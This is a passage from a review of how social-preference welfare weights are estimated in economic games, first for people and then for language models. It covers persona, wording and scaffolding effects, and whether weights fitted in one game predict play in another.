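| Charity as recipient | slightly lower | 0.14 |
| Charity as recipient, with earned money | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| The same, with an assistant collecting in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Earning the money made the largest difference. When the experimenters gave participants the money, 15 percent gave the charity nothing, compared with 47 percent when participants had worked for it. People who later gave nothing in the square had donated an average of €1.96 out of €5 when the money was a windfall.

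The high correlation of 0.65 is closer to retest stability than to carry-over between different games, because the last game was nearly the same as the situation it was compared with. In both, an assistant with a bucket asked for a donation to a well-known charity in almost the same words. This similarity did not help to predict interest in volunteering, which had a correlation of only 0.02 with donations.

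The result also limits how much noise can explain. Two measures cannot correlate at 0.65 unless each has a reliability of at least 0.42. If the standard dictator game had a reliability of 0.5 and measured the same disposition as the donation, the two should have correlated at 0.46 or higher. They correlated at 0.21, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.39. The setting must therefore matter too, unless the standard game's reliability is well below 0.5.

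Economists also disagree about which everyday behaviour a game should predict. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) reviewed 52 papers in leading journals and found that researchers had linked the games to 46 field settings, including household bargaining, tipping and the choice of tattoos. Without an agreed list, researchers can dismiss a failed prediction as irrelevant and invent an analogy afterwards to justify a successful one. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla therefore compiled a guide from the literature and a survey of experimental economists, so that researchers running future tests can specify in advance which behaviour a game should predict.

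List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, argues that laboratory and field experiments estimate different parameters, so a different field result does not show that the laboratory estimate was wrong. That is a fair defence of the laboratory, but a tester who needs a forecast still has to infer one parameter from the other. List cites a project by Huber and colleagues that randomly assigned thousands of people to different experimental designs, all testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The results varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. If welfare weights vary as much, the true uncertainty of an estimate is almost twice the standard error from a single design.

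### Which pairs of games the evidence supports

A tester can rarely tell in advance which motives will dominate in a new game. The tester can more easily check whether the new game requires a guess about others, whether the other player has already acted, and whether the options, labels and source of the money match those in the original game.

| Source | Destination | Supported use |
|---|---|---|
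| Allocation choices at several prices, both ahead and behind | Other allocation choices | Forecasting individual choices |
| Allocation choices | Second moves in trust games and prisoner's dilemmas | Ranking people by how likely they are to cooperate |
| Allocation choices | Simultaneous contributions | Weak ranking, better if the tester also asks for expectations |
| Second move in a prisoner's dilemma | Offers, contributions and first moves | Ranking, based on one study of 61 people |
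| Lowest acceptable ultimatum offer | Contributions and first moves | None |
| One standard game | One act in ordinary life | Very little |
| Many rounds of standard games | Average behaviour over several days | Ranking |
| A game that closely copies a real situation | Behaviour in that situation | Ranking, for that situation only |

When only the ranking carries over, the tester can estimate the level from a pilot group that plays the destination game. For instance, the model predicts that everyone above the β threshold cooperates and everyone below it defects. The rates at which people above and below the threshold reciprocated cooperation at Royal Holloway would be a better starting point for forecasting another group in the same game.

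## How persona, wording and scaffolding move a language model's estimated weight

A tester can send a language model the same prompt a thousand times, clearing the context each time so that no answer affects the next. This almost eliminates sampling noise, which limited most of the human studies. But the answers may reveal little about how the model will respond to a different prompt.

### What counts as one subject

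Larger language models often give identical answers when the same prompt is repeated. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 100 answers from each of four models in five decisions, including dictator and ultimatum games over $100. As a share of the possible range, the standard deviation averaged 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.05 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.23 for people. In all 100 runs, GPT-4o gave exactly half as a dictator and was willing to accept $1 as a responder. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had a spread of 0.22, almost the same as the human one, but the human spread partly reflects differences between people, while Llama's comes from one model answering the same prompt differently.

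Users can also change this spread by setting the temperature. A model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature). Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is the logit choice rule with scores in place of utilities. When the whole answer is a single token, halving the temperature doubles choice precision and leaves the favoured option unchanged. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, testers can read the scores instead of sampling answers.

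Offers can differ much more between prompts than between samples from the same prompt. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models for ultimatum game offers, 50 times per prompt. They varied the stake from $10 to $10,000, whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the responder was a person or an AI. These details explained between 84 and 94 percent of the variation in offers for four of the models, but 29 percent for GPT-5 mini and 14 percent for Mistral 7B. When it played for itself, DeepSeek's model offered another AI about 54 percent of $10 but only 6 percent of $10,000, according to their regression. It offered a person half at every stake.

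Collecting more answers to the same prompt doesn't average out differences between prompts. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 percentage points among answers to one prompt and 15 among the averages for different prompts, so that prompts account for 90 percent of the variance. A tester who collects 800 answers to one randomly chosen prompt will estimate the average over all prompts with a standard error of 15 points. Collecting 50 answers to each of 16 prompts, also 800 in total, reduces the standard error to about 4 points.

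The experimental subject is therefore the model together with its prompt and scaffolding. A β reported for "GPT-4o" is an average over whichever prompts the study used.

### Estimates from single tasks

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, fitted Fehr and Schmidt's model to dictator-game offers from open-weight models, most of which tended to offer around half. They could not fit it to Gemma 3, which always offered nothing. For the other models, they estimated β, the dislike of being ahead, at between 1.5 and 3.7, except for Llama 4 Maverick, which usually offered very little and had a β of 0.17. These figures are in the notation used here; the paper uses α for the dislike of being ahead and β for the dislike of being behind, and reports both in logs. They conclude that most of these models are more averse to inequality than people are.

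Taken literally, a β above 1 describes an agent that would destroy its own money just to shrink its lead, and no finite w corresponds to it. The estimates are better read as "above 0.5", because giving away a dollar always cost exactly a dollar. The offers determine only how steeply utility rises up to the equal split and how steeply it falls beyond it, both relative to the noise. These two quantities are not enough to estimate α, β and the noise separately. For example, a β of 1.5 with an α of 2 implies exactly the same choice probabilities as a β of 1 with an α of 0.75 and half the noise. The offers do suggest that most of these models put a weight of more than 1 on the other player when ahead, while people in dictator games average 0.63.

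Some of the models may also have responded as if the game had different rules. Gemma 3's explanation described a bet that the other player would accept a small amount, and Phi 4's cited evidence about which offers people usually accept. Neither consideration matters here, because the dictator keeps the whole pot if the other player refuses.

In the ultimatum game, the lowest share a model would accept gives α. The last column below applies the indifference formula to the average thresholds that Araujo and Uhlig report.

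| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 16% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% | 1.3 |

The human average in strategic games is 0.73, and only the two smallest models exceed it. These averages also cover large differences between situations. Llama 3.2 demanded at least half in three of the four situations, which would make α too large to estimate, but accepted far less in the fourth, when it played for itself against another AI.

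The models mostly justified offers above half as protection against rejection, so these offers may not reflect a very high weight on the responder. Mistral, for example, advised a person to keep $1 and offer $9 so that the responder would be sure to accept. In the revised version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig also attribute the "altruistic" offers to this risk. A model's explanation doesn't prove what produced its answer, but comparing its offers with its dictator gifts is a further check, since only ultimatum offers can be rejected. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) found that only five of ten leading models offered more as proposers than as dictators.

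Newer products may behave less strangely. In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu repeated Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini Pro, and all five offered between 30 and 47 percent. Consumer chatbots usually come with their makers' system prompts, so both the model and its scaffolding differ from the original experiment. Most published estimates of social weights are for models their makers had replaced by late 2026, and the effects may be larger or smaller in newer models.

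### Personas

Instructing a model to be selfish can change its choices more than replacing it with a competitor's model. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested the web versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard available between November 2023 and January 2024. In their trust game, both players started with 12 points, and the sender's transfer was tripled before it reached the receiver. The models played with no persona, with a selfish persona and with an unselfish one. Ou and colleagues compared them with 82 women from an earlier experiment. They classed women who had given less than 10 percent in a dictator game as selfish and those who had given at least 30 percent as unselfish.

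| Single-round game | Sent, selfish | Sent, unselfish | Returned, selfish | Returned, unselfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 23% | 73% | 7% | 50% |
| Claude | 20% | 87% | 0% | 38% |
| Bard | 49% | 66% | 17% | 37% |
| People | 49% | 66% | 18% | 20% |

Across all the games, changing the persona affected choices 2 to 2.5 times as much as changing the model did. The type of game (one round, six rounds, or six rounds with a chance of ending early) had almost no effect on the share returned, and its effect on the share sent was 18 percent as large as the persona's.

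In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a receiver with a β below 0.5 returns nothing, and one with a β above 0.5 returns enough to equalize the payoffs. If the sender passes on 8 points, that means returning 16 of 36, or 44 percent. The two personas thus roughly correspond to a β on either side of 0.5. The groups of women that differed in dictator giving returned almost the same share, so measured selfishness made far less difference to the share returned than the word "selfish" in a model's prompt did.

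Ou and colleagues collected 600 to 700 single-round games per model and persona. Each request produced 30 games in which the model played both roles, so the games for each combination came from just over 20 independent requests.

Personas that describe a person's background have weaker effects. Cook and colleagues gave seven models 60 fictional American identities, with details such as age, occupation and home town. The identity explained 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's dictator offers but only 1 to 6 percent for the other six models. Wang and colleagues found that a demographic or occupational persona made a statistically significant difference to 36 percent of the decisions they tested. Occupations did so more often (48 percent) than age, gender, education or ethnicity (26 percent). These percentages include significant changes of any size, and even a one-dollar shift is significant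 when a model gives the same answer 100 times in a row.

The two kinds of persona plausibly differ because calling a persona selfish nearly specifies the weight, while calling it a 54-year-old secretary from Dallas leaves the weight almost entirely open. Abels and colleagues also used personas that state priorities outright, and their fitted weights broadly follow those priorities.

### Wording

Cook and colleagues described the same dictator game in three ways. The model advised the dictator, played the dictator in a game described in the third person, or played in a game described as "between us". The offers below come from their regressions.

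| Model | Advising | Playing, third person | Playing, first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

OLMo 2 barely reacted, while Llama 4 Scout went from giving nothing to giving nearly half.

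Cook and colleagues then disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. A trader may offer an institutional buyer a discount on a position worth $100,000, and gets the full market price if the buyer refuses. The payoffs kept the same structure, but both Llama 4 models now offered nothing, and other models also offered less. The models' reasoning suggests that the disguise stopped them from recalling research on dictator games. It may also have invoked a different norm, since people don't expect currency traders to share. Renaming the prisoner's dilemma had a similar effect on American students.

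Even switching the answer format from a free numerical answer to a list of 21 options significantly changed 11 of the 20 decisions that Wang and colleagues compared.

Buchanan and Foster studied how the order of a list affects a model's choices, using investments instead of social decisions. All twelve models, some of them proprietary, ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option to another position changed how strongly a model favoured it. Adding a clearly inferior third option also changed the strength of preference between the original two. Such effects alter the choice only when the model is close to indifferent.

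A welfare weight is the price at which an agent is indifferent, so even a small bias toward the first option can shift the estimate. Suppose a model has a w of 0.5 but treats whichever option comes first as worth an extra 15 cents. It will pay up to 65 cents to give the other party a dollar when the generous option comes first, but only 35 cents when it comes second. Presenting every choice in both orders and averaging the results recovers 0.5. Abels and colleagues cite further evidence on order effects, including *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2026).

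### Scaffolding

In Cook and colleagues' dictator games, asking a model to justify its offer changed the offer by at most about 6 percentage points. Training a model to reason before it answers made more difference when the game was worded in the first person. Phi 4 offered 54 percent, while Phi 4 Reasoning, a version with this training, offered 36 percent. When the game was worded in the third person, the two models' offers were nearly identical.

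Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models distribute tasks among a dozen recipients of unequal ability. Capping the length of the models' output, which leaves less room for reasoning, strengthened their existing preference for efficiency over equality. Threats and temptations in the prompt pushed them towards equality. The allocator had no payoff of its own, so these results show how a model weighs other parties' interests against each other, not how it weighs its own payoff against theirs.

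Seeing its earlier answers can make a model's choices look more consistent. Wang and colleagues scored each model on 25 allocation choices with an index that equals 1 when some utility function could explain all the choices. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.97 when it received one question at a time and could see its earlier answers, but 0.76 when all 25 questions were in a single prompt. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to 1 with the single prompt. Part of the consistency in the first format may come from models copying their earlier answers.

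#### Repeated play

In the repeated trust game, the human senders in Ou and colleagues' comparison group adjusted to their partners, sending about 14 percent more after the receiver had returned 10 percent more. The models hardly reacted, or reacted in the opposite direction. The amounts they sent also varied widely across similar games. For example, Claude with a selfish persona sent 20 percent in the single-round game, 66 percent in the first of six rounds, and 18 percent in the first round when a die could end the game early.

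*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tracks an estimated weight round by round. Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro repeatedly choose quantities, and each earns its own quantity times (15 − total quantity). Two selfish agents would each choose 5 and earn 25. If both choose 3.75, each earns about 28.

An extra unit changes an agent's own profit by 15 − 2 · own − other, where "own" and "other" are the two quantities, and it lowers the other agent's profit by the other agent's quantity. An agent that stops short of its selfish best choice therefore appears to have the weight

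w = (15 − 2 · own − other) / other

Both agents started at a quantity of 5, so their estimated weight, w, was 0. One agent then cut its quantity to 4, which gave a w of 0.4, and later to 3.75. By the fifth round both had settled at 3.75, where w is 1. After the experimenters made one agent defect, Yao and colleagues estimated the other agent's w at 0, and it recovered once the defector made amends. It was down to 0.6 in the ninth of ten rounds and back to 0 in the last.

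This drift is poor evidence of a changing preference. The first agent's quantity stayed at 3.75 once it got there, and its fitted weight rose from 0.5 to 0.875 and then to 1 only because the other agent was cutting its own quantity. If the first agent expected the other to match it all along, the same choices imply a constant weight of 1. An agent that valued the other's profit would also have no reason to stop cooperating in the last round. The cooperation looks more like an attempt to encourage future cooperation, which has no value when the game is about to end.

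The agents also had instructions to this effect. An example prompt from Yao and colleagues' other game explains how the players gain from collaborating and recommends matching cooperators and punishing exploiters. Prompts that told agents to maximise only their current-round profit led to the selfish outcome. Cooperation also broke down when the agents could see only the total quantity, or when one of them valued the good much more than the other. The published results come from a few illustrative runs, so they do not establish how often these outcomes occur.

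#### Discussion in groups

Agents can influence one another even when they are all copies of the same model. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to break a moral rule for the greater good. The models answered alone or after six rounds of discussion in groups of two or three copies. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8 when the dilemma involved harming someone directly, but had no significant effect when the harm was indirect. Gemma 3 shifted the most, while GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

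The models had nothing at stake, so their ratings are not welfare weights. But the reasons for the shift could matter for weights. Some models became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, which might bring the partner and outsider weights closer together in a game. Others became less sensitive to moral norms. A tester who measures one agent and then deploys a team of its copies may therefore rely on the wrong estimate.

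### Does movement mean there is no preference?

One explanation is that the estimated weights are artefacts. The model would then be repeating whichever answer about fair divisions the wording calls up from its training text, without weighing anyone's payoff. Alternatively, a model may follow instructions consistently and have a stable weight under each set of them, as a lawyer can bargain hard for one client and gently for another.

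Araujo and Uhlig could predict most models' offers from the stake and the types of player, but this doesn't show that a weight explains the offers. A list that assigned an arbitrary offer to every prompt would be just as predictable, yet unlike a weight, it could not predict answers to new prompts.

A model can change its weight and still be consistent if the prompt gives it a reason to. An adviser is supposed to look after the client, so Llama 4 Scout can sensibly recommend giving nothing and still give half when it plays for itself. A selfish persona is also a reason, because it is an instruction to lower w. The grammatical person of the prompt, the order of the options and the place where the persona appears give no reason to value anyone's payoff differently. Yet in Cook and colleagues' experiment, moving the persona between the system prompt and the user's message changed Gemma 3's offers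 by 18.5 points. For the other six models the change was 3 points or less.

There is some evidence that a model's weight is stable under fixed instructions. Many of Wang and colleagues' personas changed a model's decisions in games, but none significantly changed how consistent its allocation choices were, meaning how compatible they were with a single utility function. This is a weak test, because an agent that always keeps everything gets a perfect consistency score, and the models could see their earlier answers.

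Cook and colleagues changed a model's internal activity directly. They recorded the activity under pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they called the agent rational or fair, then added the difference back while the model played. The difference came from the currency version of the game, but adding it also moved offers in the ordinary dictator game, towards nothing or towards half depending on its sign. The model therefore seems to use some of the same internal processing to trade fairness against profit under both wordings of the game, even if its default offers differ.

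*Do LLMs Have Desires?* finds coherent preferences in recent models' choices between pairs of outcomes, then applies a more demanding standard by using writing tasks to test whether those preferences also work as incentives. Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which Abels and colleagues cite, reports a gap between preferences and incentives. For a tester who only wants to predict choices, that gap matters less than whether the estimated weight stays stable when the wording changes.

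To separate the effect of a persona from the effect of its wording, a tester could write ten personas in ten wordings each and estimate the weight w for all 100 prompts, randomising the order of the options. Suppose differences between personas account for a variance of 0.08 in w, and differences between wordings of the same persona account for 0.02. Estimates from two wordings of the same persona would then correlate at 0.8, and the persona would largely determine the weight. If the variances were swapped, the correlation would be 0.2, and the estimate would mostly reflect phrasing. The tester should also check whether each estimated weight predicts choices at prices that weren't used to estimate it.

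The existing studies cover only parts of this design. Ou and colleagues found large persona effects but did not systematically reword the personas. Abels and colleagues (October 2026) used one wording per persona and one description per game, and they acknowledge that the effect of rephrasing is untested. Cook and colleagues did vary the wording, but their personas hardly affected most models. The evidence so far rules out a single weight for each model. It supports a weight for each set of instructions only in some models, such as OLMo 2, whose dictator offers barely changed with the description. Until someone runs the full design on current frontier models, a tester can measure the weight under the exact prompt and scaffolding planned for deployment, repeat the measurement with several rewordings, and use the spread of the results as the margin of error.

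## Whether weights fitted in one game predict a language model's play in another

If a model's weight is stable under fixed instructions, an estimate from one game should predict its choices in another game with the same instructions. Abels and colleagues published the most direct test of this in October 2026. They had three open-weight models play three games and complete a battery of elicitation tasks, all under the same 25 conditions. They estimated weights separately from each game and from the battery, then used each game's estimates to predict choices in the other two games.

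### The utility function and the allowance for mistakes

The utility function covers the agent's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between them, and an environmental outcome that never adds to anyone's earnings. In simplified notation it reads:

U = m · [(1 − s) · own + s · partner] − q · |own − partner| + e · environment

The weight on material payoffs is m, and s is the partner's share of that weight. The weight on inequality, q, is positive if the agent dislikes inequality and negative if it likes it. The weight on the environment is e. The absolute values of m, q and e add up to 1. When q is 0, the welfare weight w is s/(1 − s), which is 1 for an agent with s = 0.5 and 0 for an agent with s = 0.

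Because the inequality term is symmetric, Fehr and Schmidt's β (dislike of being ahead) equals q/m + s, and their α (dislike of being behind) equals q/m − s. Since s cannot be negative, β is never smaller than α. The function therefore cannot describe anyone who dislikes being behind more than being ahead, which Fehr and Schmidt considered the normal case.

Abels and colleagues estimate five behavioural parameters together with the preferences:

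- choice precision, using the logit rule
- a discount factor, which lets the agent care less about later rounds
- the probability that the agent considers only the current round
- a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous choice
- a lapse rate, which is the probability of choosing at random

Without these parameters, a tester could mistake poor planning for a preference. Suppose each token contributed to a public good returns 0.7 tokens to both players, and the partner copies the agent's previous contribution. If the agent contributes an extra token, it loses 0.3 now and gains 0.7 in the next round, while the partner gains 0.7 now and loses 0.3 later, so both end up 0.4 ahead. A selfish agent that considers only the current round contributes nothing. A tester who assumed full foresight would conclude that the agent gave up 0.4 tokens to deny its partner 0.4, and would infer a weight of −1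 or lower. Conversely, a selfish agent with full foresight contributes in every round except the last, and a tester who assumed it was short-sighted would infer a weight above 3/7.

Estimating preferences and planning together reduces this problem but does not remove it, because different combinations of the two can explain the same choices. Within each game, the full model predicted choices in new scenarios better than a version that estimated preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning and choice.

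### Three games with a known partner

Each game lasts one to five rounds, and both players receive 10 tokens per round.

- In the public-good game, a contributed token returns between 0.525 and 0.975 tokens to the contributor and a separately chosen amount in the same range to the partner. Contributions help the environment in some scenarios and harm it in others, which separates concern for the partner from concern for the environment.
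- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players may lose some or all of the tokens they kept in a round if their joint contribution falls short of a threshold. With a 50 percent risk of losing everything, even a selfish agent gains by covering a shortfall of fewer than five tokens.
- In the common-pool dilemma, players choose how much effort to put into harvesting a shared resource. Each unit of effort earns less as total effort rises, and the resource collapses if too little is left.

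Abels and colleagues drew 500 scenarios per game, varying the number of rounds, the players' initial wealth, their relative returns and the environmental stakes. Each model played 100 scenarios ten times and the other 400 once under every condition, for about 315,000 plays in total.

The partner was always a script, and the prompt stated its rule. The script might contribute a fixed amount, copy the model's previous choice, or punish a low contribution for one round. The models therefore never had to guess what their partner would do, whereas people's guesses about their partners were the main difficulty in predicting their first moves and contributions.

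The 25 conditions were 24 personas and a control with no persona. Each persona was a paragraph of priorities, such as caring only about one's own payoff, only about other people's, or equally about both while also wanting less inequality. The battery had 15 elicitation tasks with 220 choices, including Bruhin and colleagues' 39 allocation choices and a version of the Equality-Equivalence Test used in Denmark. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, all much smaller than the leading proprietary models.

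### Without a persona, the two kinds of task disagree

In the elicitation tasks, all three models without a persona split the material weight about equally between themselves and the other party (w ≈ 1). In all three games, they put almost no weight on the partner (w ≈ 0). The environmental weight was also lower in the games, while the inequality weight was close to zero in both settings. Because s cannot fall below zero, the fit could in principle miss some hostility towards the partner, but the near-zero inequality weight limits how much.

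To rule out planning as the explanation, Abels and colleagues looked at the final round of each game, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In every combination of model and game, the weights from the elicitation tasks still predicted that the agent would earn less than it did. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public-good game.

The final round of the public-good game is in fact an allocation task. The script's move does not depend on the agent's current choice, and the agent knows the rule, so it faces 11 options with known payoffs for itself and the partner. An agent with a w of 1 should make the same trade-offs there as in a dictator game. Neither strategy nor expectations can explain why the models did not. Something about the presentation must matter, and there are several candidates:

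- The elicitation tasks list the payoffs, while in the games the model has to work them out from the rules.
- The games describe a partner that follows a fixed rule, and a model may see less reason to care about a script than about a passive recipient.
- The elicitation tasks resemble published experiments, and the models may have learned from their training text that people usually share in them.
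- The models answered the elicitation tasks with low reasoning effort. If they reasoned for longer in the games, that could matter too.

Abels and colleagues' design cannot separate these explanations. A direct test would give the models the final-round payoffs as a plain list of options, then add the rules, the partner and the environmental outcome one at a time.

The gap in environmental weights is harder to interpret. The environmental outcome was tokens for a non-profit organisation in most of the elicitation tasks, but in the games it was abstract units that Abels and colleagues scaled to match the monetary stakes. A model could reasonably value the two differently.

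People also seem less generous in strategic games than in dictator games, but the models' drop from about 1 to about 0 is larger and harder to explain, since the models knew what their partner would do. Abels and colleagues contrast their result with human research, where they say elicitation tasks are trusted because the scores are reliable and predict behaviour with real stakes. This overstates the contrast for strategic games, because elicitation tasks also overestimate people's cooperation and predict their first moves poorly.

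Abels and colleagues also cite research on whether models act on the beliefs they report. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability contained everything the model used, adding the diagnosis would not improve predictions of whether the patient had the condition. By one statistical test, it did improve them in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, but the improvement was small for most models. Prediction error fell by an average of about 5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. The study concerns beliefs, not social preferences, but it shows that a model's answers to direct questions can be incomplete and still informative about its decisions.

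### With personas, the estimates follow the instructions

Abels and colleagues compared the estimated weights with the target values that each persona implies. The second column of the table pools all the personas, models and weights. The last column shows the average environmental weight for the persona that cares only about the environment. The target for that weight is 1.

| Setting | Correlation with targets | Environmental weight, target 1 |
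|---|---|---|
| Collective-risk dilemma | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Public-good game | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Common-pool dilemma | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Elicitation tasks | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The models responded very differently to selfish and altruistic instructions. When the persona cared only about its own payoff, the partner's share averaged 0.05 in the games and 0.01 in the elicitation tasks. When the persona cared only about the partner's payoff, the averages were 0.93 and 0.96.

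The estimates distinguished intermediate priorities less clearly. In the games, estimates averaged 0.47 for personas with a target material weight of one third and 0.48 for those with a target of one half. The high correlations therefore depend heavily on the extreme personas. A tester could use these estimates to tell a selfish agent from an altruistic one, but not to check whether an agent gives its client's interests exactly the intended priority.

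### Predicting choices in another game

Abels and colleagues then tested carry-over in two ways, first by comparing the weights estimated for the same persona in different games. Weights from one game generally correlated with weights from another about as strongly as the targets did, and for inequality usually more strongly. Muse was the least consistent. Weights from the elicitation tasks predicted the environmental and material weights in games less well than weights from another game did, but they predicted the weight on the partner's share about as well, at least for Gemma and Qwen. The elicitation tasks could therefore rank personas by altruism even though they gave the wrong level for a model with no persona.

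In a second test, Abels and colleagues predicted actual choices in a destination game using all the parameters from a source game, including the behavioural ones, unchanged. They compared these predictions with those of an optimal planner that acts on the persona's target weights. The transferred model predicted the exact choice about as often as the planner, or more often, in most comparisons, including every transfer into the collective-risk dilemma. It did slightly worse than the planner for Qwen when the destination was the common-pool dilemma, and for Muse when common-pool estimates were applied to the public-good game.

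In every case, the transferred model also assigned a higher probability to the observed choices than the optimal planner did. The planner is easy to beat on this measure because it is almost deterministic, so it assigns very low probability to any choice except the one it ranks highest. The results for predicted outcomes, such as both players' payoffs, were mixed. Every transfer from the common-pool dilemma to the public-good game predicted these outcomes worse than the planner did.

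For all three models, weights fitted in the collective-risk dilemma best predicted play in the other two games. Abels and colleagues suggest that this dilemma shares features with both, since contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public-good game, and can prevent a collective loss, as restraint does in the common-pool dilemma. This agrees with the human evidence that estimated preferences carry over better between similar games.

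The comparison does not show how much of the success comes from the weights, because the transferred model has two advantages over the planner, its estimated weights and its estimated habits of planning and repetition. A fairer competitor would combine the target weights with the behavioural parameters from the source game. Abels and colleagues ran a similar comparison within each game and found that the estimated weights still improved the predictions, but they did not report one across games.

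### How much the instructions explain

Personas create large differences between agents, and those differences alone can produce high correlations between games. Suppose the personas set the partner's share to 0, 0.5 or 1 in equal numbers, and a model follows each instruction with an independent error in each game that has a standard deviation of 0.15. The estimates from two games will then correlate at 0.88, even though only the instruction, which the tester already knew, carries over between them.

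The results give some evidence that estimates from different games share something besides the targets. If errors were independent, two games whose estimates each correlate at 0.9 with the targets would correlate with each other at only 0.81. Abels and colleagues found correlations between games about as high as those with the targets, so the models must have departed from the instructions in similar ways in different games. For instance, a model might consistently take "care deeply about equality" to mean more than the tester intended.

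The wording of the personas could still have caused such a shared departure, since each persona was written in only one version. If a second version produced a different departure, the tester would have measured the model's response to a particular paragraph.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence about a model's default preferences, because the control condition included only three models, too few for a correlation between games to mean much. All three put almost no weight on the partner's payoff in any game. That low weight did carry over from one game to another, but assuming selfishness would have given the same forecast without any measurement.

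Abels and colleagues' results are therefore mainly evidence that agents follow their instructions consistently. This is still useful to someone who can observe an agent's behaviour but does not know its instructions, such as a company negotiating with another firm's agent, though it is less useful to the firm that wrote them.

### Comparing default behaviour across many games

Comparing many models without personas can show whether their default behavior carries over from one game to another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, with no system prompt. Cooperation rates in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Trust followed a similar pattern, with scores ranging from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5.

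Bargaining did not fit this pattern. Cooperative models did not demand less for themselves, even though an agent that puts a high weight on the other party should demand less. But average demands ranged only from 32 to 51 percent of the total, so a real relationship would have been hard to detect.

A statistical summary of behaviour across all the games also showed no single dominant trait. The two most important dimensions together explained about 35 percent of the variation between models. However, the analysis included measures that a welfare weight would not determine, such as how random or consistent a model's choices were, which weakens this result as evidence against a common weight.

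The ten-round games show why similar cooperation rates can come from different motives:

| Model | Overall cooperation | Final round | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 57% | 93% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | under 3% | 2% | 1% |

In the standard prisoner's dilemma that Affonso used, two cooperators get 3 points each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. A player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points so that the other gets 3. In the last round, this makes sense only for an agent whose weight on the other player's points, when ahead, is above two thirds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth and last, which suggests that it had been cooperating to keep the other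 player cooperative. A tester who estimated its weight from the first nine rounds would expect far too much generosity in a one-shot game.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more often than not in the last round, which future rewards cannot explain. But it almost never cooperated right after a defection, so a constant positive weight on the other player's payoff does not describe its play. Inequality aversion or reciprocity fits better.

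Estimates from one version of a model may not apply to the next. Cooperation fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. These comparisons are approximate because a model's cooperation rate depends partly on its opponents. The nine most capable models faced only scripted opponents, once per combination, while the other 16 also played each other.

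Models can also resemble people in one game but not in another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve open-weight models with published human results. Eight of the eleven models with usable data made first-round contributions to a public good that were close to the human average. None matched the human level of contributions at the end of that game or human cooperation rates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. First-round contributions were therefore not a reliable test of whether a model would match people later in the same game or in the other game.

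Bin Tareaf also tested whether models respond when the payoffs of a familiar game change. In this version of the ultimatum game, played over 100 points, rejection gave the responder 40 points instead of nothing. Under Fehr and Schmidt's model, any responder with a β below 1 should then demand more than before, and a selfish one should demand 40. Of the twelve models, only the one with reasoning training set its threshold where the new payoff required. Two moved theirs part of the way, which inequality aversion could explain. Another two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never had a clear threshold.

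A formula can turn a model's choices into a weight even if the model does not respond sensibly to payoffs, but there is no reason to expect that weight to predict its choices in a game with different payoffs. The reasoning model's success suggests that this problem may be smaller in newer models, most of which have also been trained to reason, although one model is limited evidence.

### Changing a model's generosity from inside

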